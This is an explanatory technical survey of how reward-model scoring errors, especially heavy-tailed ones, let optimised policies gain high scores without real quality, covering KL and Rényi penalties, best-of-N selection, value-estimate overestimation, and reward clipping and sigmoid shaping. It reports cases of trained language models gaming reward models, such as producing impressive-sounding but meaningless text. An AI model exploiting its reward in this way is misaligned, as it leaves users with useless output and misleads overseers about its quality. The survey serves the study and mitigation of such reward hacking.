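In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from its starting point, with no gain in true value. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

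Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². The starting policy then gives a response with an error above 10,000 once in 100 million tries. A new policy gives such responses once in 1,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before. Errors above 10,000 average 20,000 with this tail, so the average score rises by 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. The KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99999999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105

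in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The new policy makes these responses 100,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5, and it counts for only one response in 1,000. Rarer and larger errors are an even better bargain:

| Errors made more common | Chance before | Chance after | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.0105 |
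| Above 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| Above 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.0027 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that a limited divergence can raise the average of any light-tailed quantity by only a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For example, if errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0105 nats can raise their average by at most 0.145, and raising it by 20 requires a divergence of 200 nats.

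The same theorem applies to true value. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, none of the policies in the table can raise or lower its average by more than 0.145. "Catastrophic" therefore means that optimisation achieves almost nothing, not that responses become much worse. But this limit depends on true value having a light tail. If a wrong answer from the insurer's chatbot can cost any amount, a policy could go from one disastrous answer in 100 million to one in 1,000 while barely increasing the KL penalty.

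The theorem covers language models because the score depends only on the finished text, and a policy that picks one token at a time can produce any distribution over texts. A model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its scores have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat scores as heavy-tailed in practice if they can get very large and follow a heavy-tailed curve over the range that occurs.

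### Light-tailed errors that are unrelated to quality

Errors do far less damage if they are light-tailed and independent of true value. The policy that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each response's original probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β)

and V and X are independent, true value gets exactly the reweighting it would have got from a perfect reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided V itself has no maximum. If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average score rises by 2/β and the average true value by 1/β. Half of the divergence goes to waste, but the other half still buys real improvement.

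If the error X exceeds x with probability 1/x², the average of e^(X/β) is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

The contrast extends beyond KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that picks at random among all responses scoring above a threshold. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. With the 1/x² errors, responses scoring above 10 have an average true value of about 0.2, and those scoring above 100 average about 0.02, because nearly all of them are ordinary responses with huge errors. With normal errors of the same spread as V, the averages are slightly above 5 and 50.

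### What the scores of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the small model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

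Because random samples contain few extreme scores, the researchers also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring string they found was extremely improbable under Llama, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Choosing the best of 1.7 million ordinary responses would give the same divergence and raise the average score far more.

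These results suggest that scoring errors are light-tailed when KL penalties are used in ordinary practice. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only two models, and 16,000 responses are too few to show much about responses that occur once in a million. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorem for independent errors seems to rule out the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent. Features that inflate the score, such as padding or flattery, may also make a response worse.

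Zero average error is not enough to prevent this. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. To score 10, a response needs either a true value of 10, which is almost impossible, or a middling true value and an error of around 9, which is merely very rare. Nearly all high scores therefore belong to middling responses, and their true value approaches 1 as the threshold rises. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the best of the middling responses need the smallest errors, so they come to dominate.)

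*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves a more general result for best-of-N. If the errors are normal but their spread depends on true value, then as N grows, the true value of the selected response converges to the value where the spread is largest. If the spread is largest for terrible answers, best-of-N will select terrible answers once N is large enough. In six simulated settings of this kind, with N up to 512, quality clearly fell in four. The largest fall was 1.9 standard deviations, which left the selected response worse than a random one. In one of those four settings, the scores still ranked pairs of responses correctly 83% of the time.

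### Policies that exist and policies that training finds

The theorem on heavy tails shows that policies with useless high scores exist, but it does not show that training will find them. The policy learns from responses sampled during training, and a run that samples a million responses has about a 1% chance of including one that occurs once in 100 million. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which would still allow real gains.

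Training that holds the divergence at a fixed target seems less promising. Once large errors supply most of the average score, a policy can raise the score further by making those errors larger. To stay at the target, it can either lower quality or make fewer large errors, and lowering quality reduces the score much less. This argument comes from a toy model and was not tested in training.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest overestimate possible within a set of policies from the one that a particular optimiser reaches. A developer who knows how large the error can be at each distance from the starting policy can put an upper limit on the overestimate. But allowing a greater distance doesn't necessarily lead to a larger error, because the policies that training can reach may avoid the responses that the reward model scores wrongly. *When Errors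 Can Be Beneficial* describes another failure, in which a bad response that scores only slightly above average can keep the policy near it for a long time. True quality then stalls, even though the reward model still gives its highest scores to good responses.

The 1% figure is less reassuring when training can reach overrated responses through a series of small changes. For example, if a reward model overrates length, training can make answers a little longer at each step.

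### A penalty on large jumps in probability

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large jumps in probability much more heavily. At order 2, it is

ln(average of new probability / old probability)

where the average is over the new policy's responses. In the first row of the table, the ratio is 100,000 for one response in 1,000 and about 1 for the rest. The average is about 101, and the divergence is 4.6 instead of 0.0105.

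Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits how much the average score can rise, if the chance of a score above x falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. Because θ can be below 1, the result covers many heavy-tailed distributions, but it does not cover power laws such as 1/x². It bounds only the rise in proxy reward, so true value could still fall.

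They tested the idea by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model, with a larger reward model as the gold model. Because real scores look light-tailed, they made the tail heavier by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the responses but exaggerates high scores. For example, the 8th power leaves a score of 1 unchanged and turns a score of 2 into 256. With these heavy-tailed training scores, the gold model's scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

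The comparison probably makes the Rényi penalty look somewhat better than it is. Every penalty had the same weight, but Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence for the same policy, so the Rényi penalties were also stronger. A KL penalty with a larger weight might have prevented part of the collapse.

In another experiment, the policy could exploit the reward model with nonsensical text. Scores developed a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty without any artificial transformation, and the Rényi penalties reduced this effect. A reward model whose scores look light-tailed on ordinary responses may therefore produce heavier-tailed scores once a policy is optimised against it.

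### How much harm best-of-N can do

Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely. To raise the chance of a response from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000, as in the first example, N would have to be at least 100,000. A policy limited only by KL divergence has no such cap on how much more likely a response can become.

Zhang and colleagues use this property to show that, for tails of the e^(−x^θ) kind, the average score under best-of-N grows no faster than (ln N)^(1/θ). When N goes from 10 to 1,000, ln N triples, and the highest score grows by a factor of about 1.7 for normal tails (θ = 2), 3 for exponential tails (θ = 1) and 9 for θ = 0.5. For the 1/x² power law, which the theorem does not cover, it grows by a factor of about 10.

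The true value of the selected response may be more limited than its score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true values are normally distributed, the best of N responses is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. No selection method can do better than picking that response. The limit is 2.1 standard deviations for N = 10 and 3.7 for N = 1,000. If the highest score grows ninefold as N rises from 10 to 1,000, most of the increase must be error.

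High scores from a reward model can hide a loss of true value. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that the highest-scoring of N responses scores at least as high as a newly sampled one with probability N/(N + 1), which is 99% when N is 99. This is true of any reward model, including one that assigns scores at random. But the *regret*, the true value lost compared with the best policy, can grow in proportion to ε√N, where ε is the root mean square error of the scores. If true values lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model's only mistake is to overrate one response in 10,000 by 1, then ε is 0.01, but at N = 10,000, ε√N is 1, the whole range of true values.

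### Competition between right and wrong answers

A program can check the answers to mathematics and coding problems, so the true value of a response is either right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N on such problems as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. For large N, the result depends on which group's scores have the heavier upper tail. A heavy tail in the scores of right answers is harmless, or even helpful.

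Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of N normal values is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N improves at first and then deteriorates. The highest wrong score catches up when

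μc + σc√(2 ln N) = μw + σw√(2 ln N)

and solving for N gives the turnover formula:

N* = exp((μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²)

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, N* is exp(1/0.18), or about 259. N* is extremely sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. It would be about 270,000 if the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, and about 7 if they had one of 1.5.

The formula is a rough guide to when wrong answers catch up, not the best value of N. If half of all answers are right, the example gives:

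| N | Chance that the selected answer is right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 259 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 43% |

Accuracy peaks at around N = 15, long before the turnover. Using N* as a target here would lower accuracy by seven percentage points, although Yano and colleagues report good agreement between N* and the best N in their simulations.

Accuracy declines because answers with the very highest scores are less likely to be right than those with moderately high scores. In the example, an answer that scores 2.4 is right 73% of the time, but one that scores 5 is right only 42% of the time. Gui and colleagues show that the curve of accuracy against score rank fully determines how best-of-N performs. Best-of-N's accuracy at a given N is a weighted average of this curve, with most of the weight on roughly the top 1/N of scores. It can fall as N grows only if the curve turns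 down somewhere.

When true values are bounded and scoring errors are independent of them, the result of best-of-N selection at large N depends on the error distribution. With normal errors, the average true value of the chosen answer approaches the highest possible value. With exponential-type errors, it levels off below that. For example, suppose half of all answers are right, a right answer is worth 1 point more than a wrong one, and the errors have a Laplace distribution (two exponential tails back to back) with scale 1. Accuracy then levels off at 73%. With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value eventually returns to that of a random answer.

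With best-of-N, accuracy may not start to fall until N is large. In simulations with power-law errors whose exponents ranged from 2.5 to 6, accuracy clearly declined before N = 512 in every case. With an exponent of 30, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. So a developer who has tested best-of-N up to 512 can't conclude that it is safe at 5,000.

### How often wrong answers vary more

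Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. For three combinations of dataset and language model, they report the average and variance of each reward model's scores for right and wrong answers, which makes 18 comparisons. Right answers had the higher average in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16.

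The turnover can still come at a very large N. On grade-school problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the averages for one reward model, RAMO, imply an N* of about 20, while those for a Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 imply more than a billion. This explains why accuracy over all problems usually kept rising up to N = 8,192, even though right answers had the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread in 71% of individual cases.

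### Choosing more cautiously or stopping early

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule to each prompt. It picks a response at random, with higher scores more likely, instead of always taking the top one. The weights range from exponential, which strongly favours the top scores, to linear, which favours them mildly. At one typical setting, a response that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5 under exponential weights, but only 1.8 times as likely under linear ones. A version of the Hill estimator, applied to the prompt's highest scores, determines the weights.

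Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" differently. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and call the tail heavy if many responses score close to the maximum. Their regret bounds favour linear weights in that case, because choosing aggressively among many near-perfect scores adds risk for little gain. The bounds favour exponential weights if high scores are rare. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences with N up to 1,024, true quality typically fell at large N under ordinary best-of-N, the linear rule stopped improving early, and the adaptive rule generally did better than both. Estimates from fewer than about 50 responses are noisy.

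Yano and colleagues instead decide when to stop sampling. After at least 32 responses, they fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, without labels showing which answers are right. They assume that the group with the higher mean contains the right answers, and they stop if the other group has the larger spread and the estimated N* is no larger than the number of responses so far. The assumption was wrong in 11% of cases, but stopping could do harm only in the 1.4% of cases where the right answers also had the larger spread.

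The results for a reward model based on Llama 3.1 show what the rule can and can't do:

| | N = 32 | N = 8,192 | Up to 8,192, with early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All problems | 31.5% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| Problems where large N did harm | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The rule's main benefit so far is that it needs fewer responses. It generated 32% fewer and slightly raised overall accuracy. On the problems where large N reduced accuracy, it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost since N = 32. With three Skywork models, it generated 21–28% fewer responses and changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

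Gui and colleagues use answers already marked right or wrong to test whether the top-scoring eighth of responses is less accurate than average. If so, they use half of the data to choose a cap on N and the other half to check it. They applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The top eighth was less accurate than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation.

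In one severe failure, accuracy on code fell by 16.5 percentage points between N = 1 and N = 32 for a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the same size as the one whose scores looked roughly normal to Kwa and colleagues. Capping N raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six failing combinations, but by only 0.85 points across all 65.

The researchers also compared three ways to predict where a cap would help. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranked a case where the cap helped above one where it didn't, so a useless predictor would get 0.5. Accuracy in the top eighth got 0.983 and ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs got 0.972, a difference too small to show which is better. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no marked answers, got 0.355. Scores alone do not show whether the highest ones belong to right or wrong answers, so this result is a reason for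 caution about any rule based only on the shape of the score distribution. That includes the rule by Hsu and colleagues, although Gui and colleagues did not test it directly.

Marked answers are easy to get for code that a program can test, but the insurer would need experts to judge its chatbot's advice. To set the cap, it could use 32 marked responses per prompt to find the best N up to 32, but it would have no evidence about N = 1,000. In the six failing combinations, a softer selection rule based on score ranks gained 9.16 points, almost as much as the 9.24 gained with the cap.

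## Clipping, rescaling and saturating rewards and value estimates

Developers often cap or compress scores before training a policy on them, because a few enormous scoring errors can make a KL penalty ineffective. They treat value estimates, which predict total future reward, similarly. This usually makes training more stable, but most of the methods also discard information about unusually large outcomes.

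### Predictions that learn from other predictions

In reinforcement learning, a system takes a series of actions and receives a reward after each one. Its *return* is the total of its future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each step of delay reduces what a reward counts for by 1%. A *value estimate* is a network's prediction of the average return if the system takes a particular action in a particular situation. Many methods train this network after every step, using the target

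reward + γ × highest value estimate in the next situation

The network therefore learns partly from its own predictions, which is called *bootstrapping*.

Suppose every reward is 1, so the true value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the network gives an untried action a value of 500, the target one step earlier is 1 + 0.99 × 500 = 496. The error shrinks by only 1% per step, so the estimate is 462 ten steps earlier and 246 a hundred steps earlier. Because all these estimates come from the same network, raising them may also raise the estimate for the untried action, and then the error grows.

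Underestimates don't cancel out overestimates, because taking the highest estimate favours overrated actions, just as the search for new materials favoured overrated candidates. If ten actions are each worth 50 and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate averages about 65. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that bootstrapping then spreads these overestimates.

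### Learning from a fixed dataset

A system that can act will often correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting less reward than it predicted and lowering its estimate. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the system learns from a fixed set of past actions and can't test its estimates by acting, so the error remains.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) called this *extrapolation error* and showed how severe it could be. In one experiment, two systems learned to control a simulated hopping robot from identical data, but only one of them had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another, a system learned from a million steps by an expert but soon preferred actions the expert had never taken. Its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

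Fujimoto and colleagues addressed the problem by restricting the choice of actions. A generative model generates actions similar to those in the data, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the system takes the one with the highest value estimate. They prove that a simple version does at least as well as whoever produced the data, starting from any situation in the dataset, if the problem has finitely many situations and no randomness.

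Most current remedies still follow this idea or add pessimism. *SMAC* (2026) lists three main approaches: keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, keeping untried actions out of the training target, and lowering value estimates for unfamiliar actions. The last is the conservative training described earlier for materials. Some newer methods allow a little extrapolation, which can help if it stays close to the data, according to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

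Part of the problem is that ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, so value estimates that rise at the edge of the recorded actions keep rising beyond it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that recorded actions in four datasets averaged 62–84% of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest value estimates averaged 95–99%. Normalising the signals inside the network, a common remedy, hardly changed this.

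The researchers therefore trained the network to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions, such as ones 100 times larger than the robot can perform. This made the estimates slope downwards past the edge of the data. They also multiplied all the rewards by a constant and used normalisation, which together helped the network distinguish recorded actions from unfamiliar ones. In their two-input demonstration, the true value kept rising outside the data, so the lower predictions were less accurate. They were still useful because they kept the policy near actions whose results were known.

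### A return of 500 when the assumed maximum is 100

In the example with rewards of 1, no return can exceed 100, so capping value estimates at 100 would only remove errors. More often, the maximum is a guess based on past returns. A return of 500 may then be real, and the developer has to decide how the network should learn from it.

Large targets are disruptive because they cause large changes to the network. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) show that under squared error, updates to a network's lower layers grow with the square of the targets' scale, so making all targets five times larger makes those updates about 25 times larger.

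*Reward clipping* is the simplest response. DQN, an early system for playing Atari games, replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, but DQN learned from it as if it had earned 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that this changes the goal, because the system learns to collect frequent rewards instead of large ones. Clipping rewards also doesn't necessarily limit the return. With a cap of 100, a single reward of 500 counts as 100, but five rewards of 100 still add up to 500.

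*PopArt*, an alternative to clipping, rescales targets using a running mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each new target Y, it first updates μ and σ, giving Y a weight of β, and then trains the network on (Y − μ)/σ. It also adjusts the network's last layer so that the change of scale doesn't alter any existing predictions. Suppose past returns have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, and β is 0.01. A return of 500 is 18 standard deviations above the old mean. After the update, the mean is 54.5 and the standard deviation is 51.2, so the network trains on a target of 8.7. However large the return, the rescaled target can't exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is about 9.9 in this example.

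A *logarithmic transform* compresses large values much more than small ones. A common version, symlog, replaces x with ln(1 + x) if x is positive and with −ln(1 − x) if it is negative. A return of 100 becomes 4.6 and a return of 500 becomes 6.2. The transform preserves the order of returns but not their averages. If an action returns 0 or 500 with equal probability, the transformed returns average 3.1, which converts back to a return of 21, while the true average is 250.

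The fourth option is to predict a distribution over bins. With bins from 0 to 100, a return of 500 usually goes in the top bin and counts as 100. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes the trade-off in choosing the range. A narrow range cuts off extreme returns, but widening it with the same number of bins makes each bin coarser. Stretching 100 bins from 0–100 to 0–500, for example, widens each one from 1 to 5. Returns near the limit can also be distorted, because a popular method spreads each target over neighbouring bins in a bell shape. If the target is exactly 100 and the bell has a standard deviation of 5, half of the bell falls outside the range and the remaining half averages about 96.

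| Method | 100 becomes | 500 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping a single reward at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PopArt, after its update | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Symlog | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Bins from 0 to 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only PopArt preserves the relative sizes of differences between returns. It therefore offers little protection if the 500 is a mistake, because the network will learn to predict it.

### Which methods developers use

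PopArt's early results on Atari depended on the rest of the system. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on 57 games. With PopArt, its median score was 110% of human level with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. Without PopArt, the medians were about 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped ones. But *Observe and Look Further* (2018) found PopArt significantly worse than a transform that compresses large values. In that system, the training data contained very high rewards from the start, so the network may have made damaging updates before PopArt's running statistics adapted. By 2021, compression was the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Clipping also remained hard to beat on Atari. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes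 this to the design of many Atari games, in which collecting many rewards of any size is a good strategy. Ignoring size in the same way would not be a good strategy for flood losses.

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes binned values as widely adopted and names two recent systems that use them, SimbaV2 and BRC. Some developers combine bins with logarithms. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), on walking robots, uses 255 bins on a symlog scale because its rewards vary by orders of magnitude. A top bin at 20 on such a scale would represent a return of about 485 million. A network with these bins can avoid the averaging problem by converting each bin back to a return before taking the average.

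However, the main reason for using bins seems to be that networks learn better with them. *Start Classifying* (2026) tested this in PPO, a method for training language models that uses a value estimate to judge whether each response did better than expected. The only reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so no return could fall outside the bins. On five sets of competition mathematics problems, replacing squared error with 101 bins and bell-shaped targets raised average accuracy from 15.9% to 18.7%. Putting each target in a single bin instead lowered it to 14.9%, so bins alone don't explain the improvement. The bell-shaped targets also made the value estimates better calibrated.

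The choice of range matters more when returns change during training. A robot that falls over immediately has much lower returns than one that has learned to run, so a range that suits one may not suit the other. Chang and colleagues let the system learn the ends of the range, widening it when too much of the target distribution falls outside. The learned range performed as well as a fixed one on most robot-control tasks and better on some, especially with humanoid robots. It removes the need to guess a maximum beforehand, but it can adapt only to returns that the system has already encountered or predicted.

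### Passing reward-model scores through a sigmoid

Developers can also limit the scores that a reward model gives to a language model's responses. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the raw score r with

sigmoid(r − r_ref) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the score of a response that the starting model gave to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the result is the probability that a person would prefer the new response. Moving from the reference score to one point above it raises the reward by 0.23, but moving from five points above to six raises it by only 0.004.

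They tested this by training Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. Another language model then judged each trained model's responses against the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for length, because judges often favour longer responses.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model, for comparison | 50% |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
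| Clipped to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Min–max scaling, using the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

With raw scores, the reward kept rising while responses became useless. One model was asked for slides on microchips in aerospace and produced a string of impressive technical words that meant almost nothing.

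Clipping failed completely, probably because its upper limit moved with the scores. If the running mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the limit is 3, but once the mean has risen to 10, the limit is about 11. The policy could therefore keep raising its reward indefinitely. In a separate test with fixed limits, a lower limit reduced the damage.

The sigmoid also makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The penalty was 0.005 per nat of divergence, so with raw scores a policy could benefit from diverging by up to 200 more nats to raise its score by one point. After the sigmoid, going from five points above the reference to six justifies less than one more nat. Fu and colleagues report that increasing the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate with raw scores, so a well-chosen penalty might have achieved part of the sigmoid's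 improvement.

The 0.1% was also measured after a full pass through the data and is not the best result the raw scores achieved. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has a limited effect on the best checkpoint (saved version of the model). Its main benefit is that the developer doesn't have to stop training at the right time. When they extended training to a second pass, the win rate stayed high with the sigmoid but fell with min–max scaling.

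There is some evidence that the sigmoid flattens scores in the right place. The implied preference probability matched the judged win rate fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. Higher scores predicted quality much less well, so compressing them lost little useful information.

### Where bounds matter less

The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, a training method that doesn't use a value estimate. GRPO generates several responses to each prompt and rewards each one by how far its score is above or below the group's average. Gemma2-2B was stable with both raw and sigmoid rewards. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw rewards but ended near 62% with sigmoid rewards. With Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw rewards (84%) than with sigmoid rewards (81%).

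Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the sigmoid works partly by stabilising the value estimate. GRPO's own rescaling probably matters too, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three responses score 5, 5.5 and 6 points above the reference. GRPO rescales the raw scores to −1.2, 0 and 1.2. If the sigmoid is applied first, it squeezes the scores to between 0.993 and 0.998, but GRPO then stretches them to −1.3, 0.2 and 1.1, which undoes most of the compression.

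Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used GRPO and found clipping to be of secondary importance. They trained a small Llama model on grade-school mathematics with a learned reward and varied only the limits on that reward:

| Limits on the reward | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
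| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| None | 58% |

The results follow no clear pattern, so the differences may come from chance variation between training runs. Fanconi and colleagues also updated the reward model three times for every policy update, using the policy's latest responses, so the reward model had a chance to correct its mistakes when the policy found a kind of response it overrated. In the experiment with Gemma2-2B, the reward model stayed fixed, so the policy could exploit the same mistake throughout training. Clipping may therefore be essential when the reward model is fixed, even if it is unimportant when the reward model is updated during training.

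### Bounding gains and bounding losses

The main objection to bounds is that they hide the difference between a bad outcome and a catastrophic one. Under the sigmoid, a response 5 points below the reference gets a reward of 0.007, and one 50 points below gets practically zero. The reference gets 0.5, so even the most harmful response's reward is at most 0.5 lower. Suppose a change of style raises the usual score, before the sigmoid, by 0.1 but adds a 1% chance of a disastrous answer. The average reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.52, so training favours the change.

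This objection is weaker than it looks for reward models trained on comparisons, because their raw scores don't measure harm either. It is much stronger when the reward is a measured quantity such as money.

Suppose the insurer's planner must choose between two layouts. Layout A costs 20 million in flood losses every year. Layout B usually costs 5 million but has a 1% chance each year of costing 2 billion. A has the lower average annual loss, at 20 million against about 25 million. If the planner counts every loss above 100 million as 100 million, B's average appears to be about 6 million and the planner chooses B. It also wrongly chooses B if it averages the logarithms of the losses, even though 2 billion still has a larger logarithm than 100 million. With PopArt, the planner would still choose A, because subtracting a constant and dividing by another doesn't change which average is lower.

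A cap on gains usually fails more safely than a cap on losses. Suppose one investment earns 20 million every year, and another usually earns 5 million but has a 1% chance of earning 2 billion. If the planner caps gains at 100 million, it chooses the first and gives up about 5 million a year on average. If the predicted 2 billion was an error, the cap has prevented a bad choice. However, what counts as a gain depends on how the developer defines the reward. If the reward is the damage that an embankment prevents, a cap at 100 million gives the same reward for preventing a loss of 100 million as for preventing one of 2 billion, so the planner undervalues protection against a catastrophe.

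The logarithm of a sigmoid, as used in the Gemma2-2B test, limits how high a reward can go but not how low. It approaches zero for very good responses and keeps falling for bad ones, by almost one point for every point of raw score. With a reference score of zero, a raw score of −5 gives about −5 and a raw score of −50 gives −50. This method did worse than the plain sigmoid, but it also used a higher reference score, so the missing lower limit may not be the reason. The test measured ordinary preferences, so it couldn't show any benefit from scoring catastrophic responses well below merely bad ones.

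*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a lower limit more directly. It trained language models to quote useful passages from long documents, with a reward based on how much easier the document makes a passage to predict. This reward can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Adding a limit of −1 raised the score on a test of long documents from 36.2% to 37.0%, which is less than the typical variation between repeats of the test with different random seeds. Limiting losses therefore did no visible harm, but the worst outcome in this task was an irrelevant quotation.

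A cruder reward, which gave 1 to every passage above a cut-off and 0 to the rest, scored only 34.1%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward failing to distinguish precise evidence from moderately relevant text. Losing distinctions can therefore hurt performance even when no catastrophic outcome is possible.

The insurer could cap predicted savings and leave predicted losses uncapped. One false prediction of a 2 billion loss could then make the planner reject an excellent layout. That usually costs less than accepting a bad layout, and an engineer can check the prediction before the insurer gives up the layout. If losses were capped at 100 million, the engineer would see only that figure and would not know that the predicted loss had been twenty times higher.

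## Decision rules when a loss may be unbounded or irreversible

Without a cap on predicted losses, the predictions can include a 2 billion loss, but the insurer still has to weigh it against ordinary losses. The usual method is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which fails if the tail is heavy enough to make that expectation infinite. Suppose two layouts both have infinite expected losses, and the second is twice as likely as the first to produce any loss above 100 million. The second is clearly worse, but the two can't be ranked by expected loss.

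Even slight doubt about the tail can make the expected loss infinite. The insurer estimated γ at 0.3 with a standard error of 0.18, so a value of 1, where the mean becomes infinite, is almost four standard errors away. But if the insurer averages the mean loss over all possible values of γ, and gives those above 1 a total probability of one in a million, the result is still infinite.

### Infinite expected loss from an uncertain scale

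*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that the expected loss can be infinite even if the true distribution has a thin tail, as long as the distribution's scale is uncertain.

The same mathematics applies to flood losses. Suppose the logarithms of the losses follow a normal distribution with a known centre and an unknown standard deviation s. If the insurer knew that s was 1, the mean loss would be 1.65 times the median. But it has to estimate s from n past losses and average over its possible values, and the probability of large values falls only as a power of s. This average gives the log losses a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. The loss grows exponentially with its logarithm, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the mean loss is infinite for every finite n.

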